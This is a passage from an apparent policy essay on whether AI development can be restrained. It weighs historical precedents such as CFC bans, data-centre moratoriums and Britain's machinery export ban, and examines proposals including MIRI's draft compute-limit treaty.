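Restraint has lasted longer where the customer was a government. In *Automating Public Services*, Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022) counted 61 times that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand cancelled or paused automated decision systems. Some did so after lawsuits and others after officials decided the system did not work. In 2020, for instance, a Dutch court halted SyRI, which combined personal data to flag people for possible welfare fraud, and Britain's Home Office dropped an algorithm that sorted visa applications.

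These systems were already in use, and some were earning money for their suppliers. But a single public body could end each contract, so opponents needed to persuade only that body or a judge. Cancelling was still difficult because agencies had built their procedures around the software, a small-scale example of the lock-in David Collingridge described.

Cancellation was not always final. The Netherlands later passed a law allowing public bodies to share and analyse data together, which critics call "Super SyRI". Virginia effectively banned local police from using facial recognition in 2021 and allowed it again, with conditions, a year later. By contrast, Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on selling facial recognition to police in June 2020 and extended it indefinitely in 2021. Facial recognition was a tiny part of Amazon's business, and police could buy it elsewhere.

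Most of these systems were also much simpler than frontier AI, and stopping one did not slow the development of the next. The cases show that the use of a particular system can end after a customer has paid for it, but they provide little evidence about whether anyone could stop a laboratory from training a better model.

### Data centres

Frontier models need enormous data centres, which neighbours can see and local governments can block. Residents' main complaints are higher electricity bills, water use and noise, and rarely fear of superintelligence. Even so, data centre moratoriums restrict something AI companies badly want, when they are paying the most for it.

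AI Now Institute's *Bans and Moratoriums*, a guide for campaigners, lists several kinds of restriction:

- Groton, Connecticut, paused data centres larger than 5,000 square feet for a year and then banned those above 12,500 square feet, which excludes any large AI facility.
- Coweta County, Georgia, adopted a 180-day pause, and Prince George's County, Maryland, a six-month one.
- Atlanta banned data centres in one district, around its Beltline trail.
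- The utility AEP Ohio refused to connect new data centres to its grid until July 2025.

Groton tightened its restrictions even though developers had money to spend. AEP Ohio's pause ended once state regulators made large data centres commit to paying for most of the power they requested, so the industry could get connections again, but on worse terms. The guide lists examples for others to copy, so it can't show how often such efforts fail.

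James Q. Wilson's scheme helps explain why local opponents do well. A data centre's neighbours are few and bear much of the burden, so they have a reason to organise, unlike the millions of people who would each face a small share of the risk from a dangerous model. They also have a control point in the planning office. Revenue gives the developer a reason to offer the town taxes and jobs, but the town may decide they are not enough.

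Local bans are easy to avoid. After opposition to a project in Memphis, the developer moved it across the state line to Mississippi, still close to many of the same residents. China's bitcoin miners also relocated after China banned mining. For this reason, the AI Now Institute argues for statewide and national moratoriums. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a national moratorium lasting until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation.

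In July 2026 New York became the first state to halt data centre construction, imposing a one-year pause. Ars Technica's *New York bans data center construction for a year, rattling AI industry* (2026) suggested that the measure might become a blueprint for opponents of AI elsewhere. The industry evidently takes the threat seriously. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reported that OpenAI has begun a campaign to improve voters' opinion of data centres. New York's pause is less than five months old, and developers can build in other states while they wait. The state must decide by next July whether to let the pause lapse, extend it or, like Groton, replace it with a permanent measure.

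## What the evidence implies for restraining AI

Governments took CFCs off the market while they were earning billions, so early revenue alone does not make restraint on AI hopeless. The founders of Mechanize reach their pessimistic conclusion by combining it with three other claims. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, argue roughly as follows:

1. AI pays off quickly for whoever deploys it.
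2. A machine can in principle do any task, so AI is useful in nearly every industry.
3. Nothing else does the same job. A better vacuum cleaner still needs a person to push it, while a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms with nobody there.
4. A country that abstains therefore falls far behind the others.

If all four claims hold, restraint can delay AI but not prevent it. The founders accept that human cloning is an exception but think little can be learned from it, because cloning would take decades or even centuries to give a country an advantage and has been feasible for only about a generation.

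### How well the four claims hold up

AI brings in revenue early, but this is weak evidence that restraint on it will fail. In the eight cases compared earlier, chance could easily explain the link between late revenue and lasting restraint. Investors in AI are also paying mostly for profit they expect years from now.

AI's general usefulness is a bigger obstacle to restraint. American encryption controls lasted about two decades while encryption was a small business, and gave way once online shops and software companies depended on it. AI is spreading through other businesses in much the same way. But regulators could restrict the training of new AI models and leave existing ones in use, an option they lacked with encryption.

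The claim about substitutes has the most historical support, since none of the earlier cases is a lasting ban on a highly profitable technology that had no substitute. Under a ban on new models, though, the substitute is the current model, so the loss depends on how much better the next one would be. A firm that uses AI to answer customers' emails would lose little if the software stopped improving, while a firm that hopes to automate its whole research department would lose most of the benefit it expected.

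The fear of falling behind depends on how fast AI could make an economy grow. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) examined whether AI that can replace human workers could raise growth to 30% a year. If two equally rich countries grew at 30% and 3% a year, the first would be about ten times as rich as the second after a decade, a gap few governments would accept. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation and such growth this century at about even. They thought regulation could prevent such growth but probably would not. Two years later, as founders of Mechanize, they called full automation inevitable.

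A country falls behind only if others go ahead, so this is an argument that countries cannot rely on one another to hold back. Erdil and Besiroglu expect controls on AI to resemble nuclear arms control, which has worked imperfectly. Most states that considered nuclear weapons gave up the idea, but nine have them. Imperfect restraint was enough for CFCs because every tonne kept out of the air helped, but it might not be enough for superintelligence if a single uncontrolled system could cause a catastrophe.

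### Britain's ban on exporting machines

Erdil and Besiroglu admit that there are few precedents for regulating a technology that could multiply output tenfold. The closest they find is Britain's attempt to keep the Industrial Revolution to itself by banning machinery exports and the emigration of skilled workers. From the 1780s to the 1840s, people smuggled out machines and blueprints, and workers left anyway. Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English cotton mill, sailed to America in 1789 and built spinning machines in Rhode Island largely from memory. Parliament lifted the ban on emigration in 1824 and the one on machinery exports in 1843.

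Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that Britain failed to meaningfully slow the spread of its technology. That is good evidence that one country will struggle to keep a profitable technology from others that want it, but much weaker evidence about whether countries can agree to go without one. Britain used the machines as fast as it could build them, and it tried to keep them from other countries to hold back competitors, not because it thought they were dangerous. The closest modern equivalent is the American restriction on selling advanced AI chips to China.

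Britain's bans also lacked a good control point, because a mechanic could carry the design of a spinning machine in his head and any competent workshop could build one. AI depends partly on similar knowledge, since researchers who change jobs take training methods with them. But it also depends on chips that very few factories can make. Britain's experience is therefore a stronger warning about restricting AI research than about restricting AI hardware.

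### Building a substitute on purpose

Luke Drago argues that the inevitability thesis cannot be falsified. This is a fair criticism of its broadest version, the claim that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order, because anyone can say that a missing technology is merely late. Drago points out that the Aztecs put wheels on toys but never used wheels for transport, though they had people who could have pushed carts. The narrower claim about technologies with quick, overwhelming advantages is easier to test, because a lasting ban on one would refute it, provided somebody had judged the size of the advantage beforehand.

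Drago's more useful reply is that people can create substitutes deliberately. For decades, renewable energy could not compete with coal, but governments subsidised it, manufacturers learned by producing more, and it is now competitive on cost. Renewables supply about a third of the world's electricity. Drago's figure of close to half is nearer their share of generating capacity. For AI, Drago recommends tools that make workers more productive, models that each serve one person, and powerful systems limited to one field, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. People who fear losing their jobs would be eager customers for the productivity tools.

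Better refrigerants than CFCs did appear, but DuPont paid to develop them only when it expected regulation. This suggests that substitutes for advanced AI would need either large subsidies, as solar power did, or a credible restriction on advanced AI itself.

A refrigerator works about as well with either chemical, but an AI that needs a human partner may never match one that works alone. Drago thinks AI with a human partner could stay competitive for a long time but does not promise it, and argues that work on it must start while ordinary people still have money to spend. Both sides have a commercial interest in their position. The Mechanize essay ends with an invitation for software engineers to apply for jobs, and Drago's company, Workshop Labs, is building the personal models that Drago recommends.

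### Norms and visible harm

Public alarm overcame commercial interests after the Chernobyl disaster and the discovery of the ozone hole. Erdil and Besiroglu concede that large, visible failures of AI systems could also scare people into action. If so, AI's current revenue is a poor predictor of what governments would do soon after a disaster.

But a disaster might come too late, or be too severe to recover from. It might also lead to rules against only the kind of harm that people had just seen. The American AI laws with the broadest support protect children and musicians, and they do not restrict the training of more capable models.

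Moral norms work best against an act that everyone can recognise, such as implanting an edited embryo. They are harder to apply to AI training, because a training run looks much the same from outside whether it will produce a better office assistant or something dangerous. Voluntary restraint on embryo screening for IQ has ended, which showed that norms also need backing.

### Banning only superintelligence

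If restraint is easier where nobody is making money yet, its supporters could try to restrain superintelligence and leave current models alone. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposed this in *Close the Gates* (2024), before the 2025 statement on superintelligence. He wanted an indefinite cap on the computing used to train a single system and another on how fast it runs. He expected systems below the caps to provide nearly all the benefits people want from AI. His precedents include human cloning and germline engineering, two technologies without revenue.

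The obvious objection is that developers can sell each improvement on the way to superintelligence and use the revenue to help pay for the next one. Suppose, with invented figures, that reaching superintelligence takes ten years and costs $20 billion a year. If a developer had nothing to sell until the end, investors who wanted a 15% return would need the final system to be worth about $400 billion. If each year's model earned $20 billion above its running costs, that income would cover development and the final system would not need to be worth anything, so even investors who thought superintelligence was impossible would still fund the work that led to it.

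Embryo editing shows the same thing on a small scale, because Nucleus sells embryo screening and is paying for research on editing. A ban on the final product does little to deter anyone while the earlier steps are profitable. An effective AI ban has to stop development earlier, and the first model it blocks would have had customers within months.

The position of a capability limit therefore determines which precedents apply. A limit far above current models costs developers little today, but nobody knows how to tell in advance which training run will cross it. Setting the limit close to current models is safer but forbids the next product. The cost of a fixed limit can also grow over time. In September 2024, Aguirre wanted to rule out systems significantly more capable than the best at the time. Companies have since sold such systems, so the same limit would now take products away from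 paying customers.

The surviving rules on cloning toxin genes are a better precedent for AI than the bans on cloning people, because they show that a narrow restriction can last inside a profitable field. But few biotechnology companies want to clone toxins, whereas several AI companies are openly trying to build superintelligence. The toxin rules are also easier to apply than a rule against superintelligence would be, because biologists can identify a toxin gene before they start.

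### A treaty based on AI chips

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* puts the line close to current models. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that favours halting AI development, drafted it in 2025 as a treaty led by the United States and China. The limits are based on the number of calculations used in training:

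| Calculations used to train a model | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Inspectors must approve and may monitor the training |
| More than 10²⁴ | Banned |

The ban would start at about a twentieth of the computing that Aguirre estimates OpenAI used for GPT-4. Between 50 and 100 models had passed that threshold by mid-2025. People could keep using those models, but developers could not train them much further.

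To enforce the limits, the treaty would give countries 120 days to move every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, together worth about $500,000 in 2025, into declared and monitored facilities. Sixteen of these chips would take about a week to reach 10²² calculations and two years to reach 10²⁴, so a small hidden cluster would be of limited use. Members would not sell AI chips to countries outside the treaty. They could punish violations with sanctions and, as a last resort, destroy the hardware by force.

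The cases give some support to this design, because restraint held mainly where there was a strong control point. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print their finest circuits. Refusing to sell to outsiders works like the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol, which gave countries a reason to join. Permanent inspection of a profitable business is also normal. The American nuclear regulator keeps two resident inspectors at each operating commercial plant.

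Those inspectors make sure that a plant runs safely, but they don't stop its owner from ever building a better one. The arms treaties that MIRI's researchers cite did impose such limits. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, for example, the great powers scrapped dozens of warships. But governments were the only customers for battleships and were glad to save the money. Even so, the treaty lapsed at the end of 1936, after Japan withdrew. AI developers have private customers and investors who would lobby against limits from the start.

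A freeze might suit some developers because it would spare them the cost of training new models and prevent newcomers from catching up. A company with a good existing model could become more profitable for a time, which would give it a financial reason to support the treaty, like the bootleggers in Bruce Yandle's account of regulation. But shareholders who paid prices that assumed decades of growth would still lose heavily, and companies would have to compete mainly on price without new models to distinguish them.

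Better training methods would also undermine the limits. The treaty's drafters estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a training run that needs no approval could produce a model as capable as one trained today at the 10²⁴ limit. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates as high as sixtyfold a year, which would cut this to about 13 months. The draft therefore also restricts research on training methods and chips.

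Britain's experience counts most against the treaty's restrictions on research. The drafters cite American encryption controls as a precedent, but those controls restrained companies with products to sell far better than they restrained professors and hobbyists. One difference that helps the treaty is that governments could keep track of many AI researchers. The drafters put the number at the leading AI companies at around 5,000, and a much smaller group may be critical to progress.

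All of this requires the United States and China to agree. The drafters estimate that an American pause would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. Restricting CFCs was easier in this respect, because the benefits to the United States exceeded the costs even if it acted alone.

### Paying those who would lose

Compensation could turn some opponents of restraint into supporters, as the Montreal Protocol's fund did with China and India. The draft AI treaty also mentions paying for seized chips and paying researchers to do other work. The Constitution would require the American government to pay for any privately owned chips it seized. The International Science and Technology Center has paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do other work since 1994.

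Paying 5,000 researchers $1 million a year each would be fairly cheap, at $5 billion a year in total. But companies are competing for AI researchers, whereas Soviet scientists had lost their employer. Drago says Meta reportedly had to offer one researcher about $1.5 billion. A treaty that covered every employer would bring the price down by making such offers illegal, but a secret project could still make them.

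Fully compensating shareholders for a ban looks impossible. Anthropic and OpenAI are together worth about $3.4 trillion at recent prices. If a ban halved that value, compensation would come to about $1.7 trillion, or roughly 2,500 times the Montreal fund's budget for the next three years. The bill would also grow as investors became more optimistic. For Anthropic alone, it would have risen by about $350 billion between the company's listing in November and early December. A promise to compensate shareholders would also encourage people to invest in whatever the government was about to ban.

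Leaving companies something to sell is a cheaper way to reduce their loss. DuPont gave up CFCs without compensation partly because it expected to profit from their replacements. The draft treaty would let AI companies keep selling existing models and would exempt applications such as self-driving cars and medicine. But nobody has shown that these would bring in nearly as much as investors expect from the prohibited models.

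### Acting before the option disappears

Peter Barnett, who helped write the draft treaty, lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI even if they later wanted to, and judges how easily each could be reversed. He is not the Matthew Barnett who co-founded Mechanize.

| How hard it would be to reverse | Examples |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | More efficient training methods; the creation or release of a catastrophically dangerous model |
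| Difficult | Chips spread too widely to track; society comes to depend on AI |
| Possible | AI companies gain political influence; states refuse inspections |

If Barnett is right, some obstacles to restraining AI last longer than revenue. He classes the political influence of AI companies as reversible, which is consistent with the history of CFCs, where DuPont fought restrictions for years before supporting them. Dependence on the technology is harder to undo, as it was for encryption. Knowledge of how to train a dangerous model cheaply may be permanent.

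Waiting would also change what a restriction has to cover. Training a leading model takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a handful can run the finished model. Its files might take up only about a terabyte, and no known method lets one country prove to another that it has deleted every copy. Before a dangerous model exists, governments can therefore restrict only training, which leaves current sales alone and mostly threatens future profits. Afterwards, they would have to monitor the use of AI, including on small clusters as easy to hide as China's bitcoin mines, and this would threaten existing revenue too.

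The US Congress adopted its rider on embryo editing before any company was close to a product, which supports acting early. AI companies already have customers and lobbyists, so it is too late to act before the industry has revenue. Governments can still act before anyone sells superintelligence, but these companies would resist.

Acting early also means acting on less evidence, which is David Collingridge's dilemma. Excessive caution was easy to correct in the recombinant DNA guidelines, but may have been hard to correct in American nuclear power. Barnett would accept some unnecessary caution because governments can repeal a rule but cannot recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

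Barnett's immediate recommendations are much milder than a halt. Governments would find out where AI chips are, require new ones to report their location, and keep chip-making concentrated in a few countries. They would also develop ways to tell training from ordinary use, make developers report dangerous capabilities, and begin exchanging information with rivals. Companies could still sell their current models, so revenue gives them less reason to resist these measures than to resist a ban. Chip-makers might object more, because Barnett would also have small buyers rent computing and limit direct chip sales to them.

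Barnett says nobody can identify the point of no return in advance. He counts a model as dangerous if it can substantially help to develop a more dangerous successor, even if it is harmless itself. Anthropic warns about faster progress in its stock market filing, which suggests that such a model could be close. The company already has customers waiting for what it builds next.
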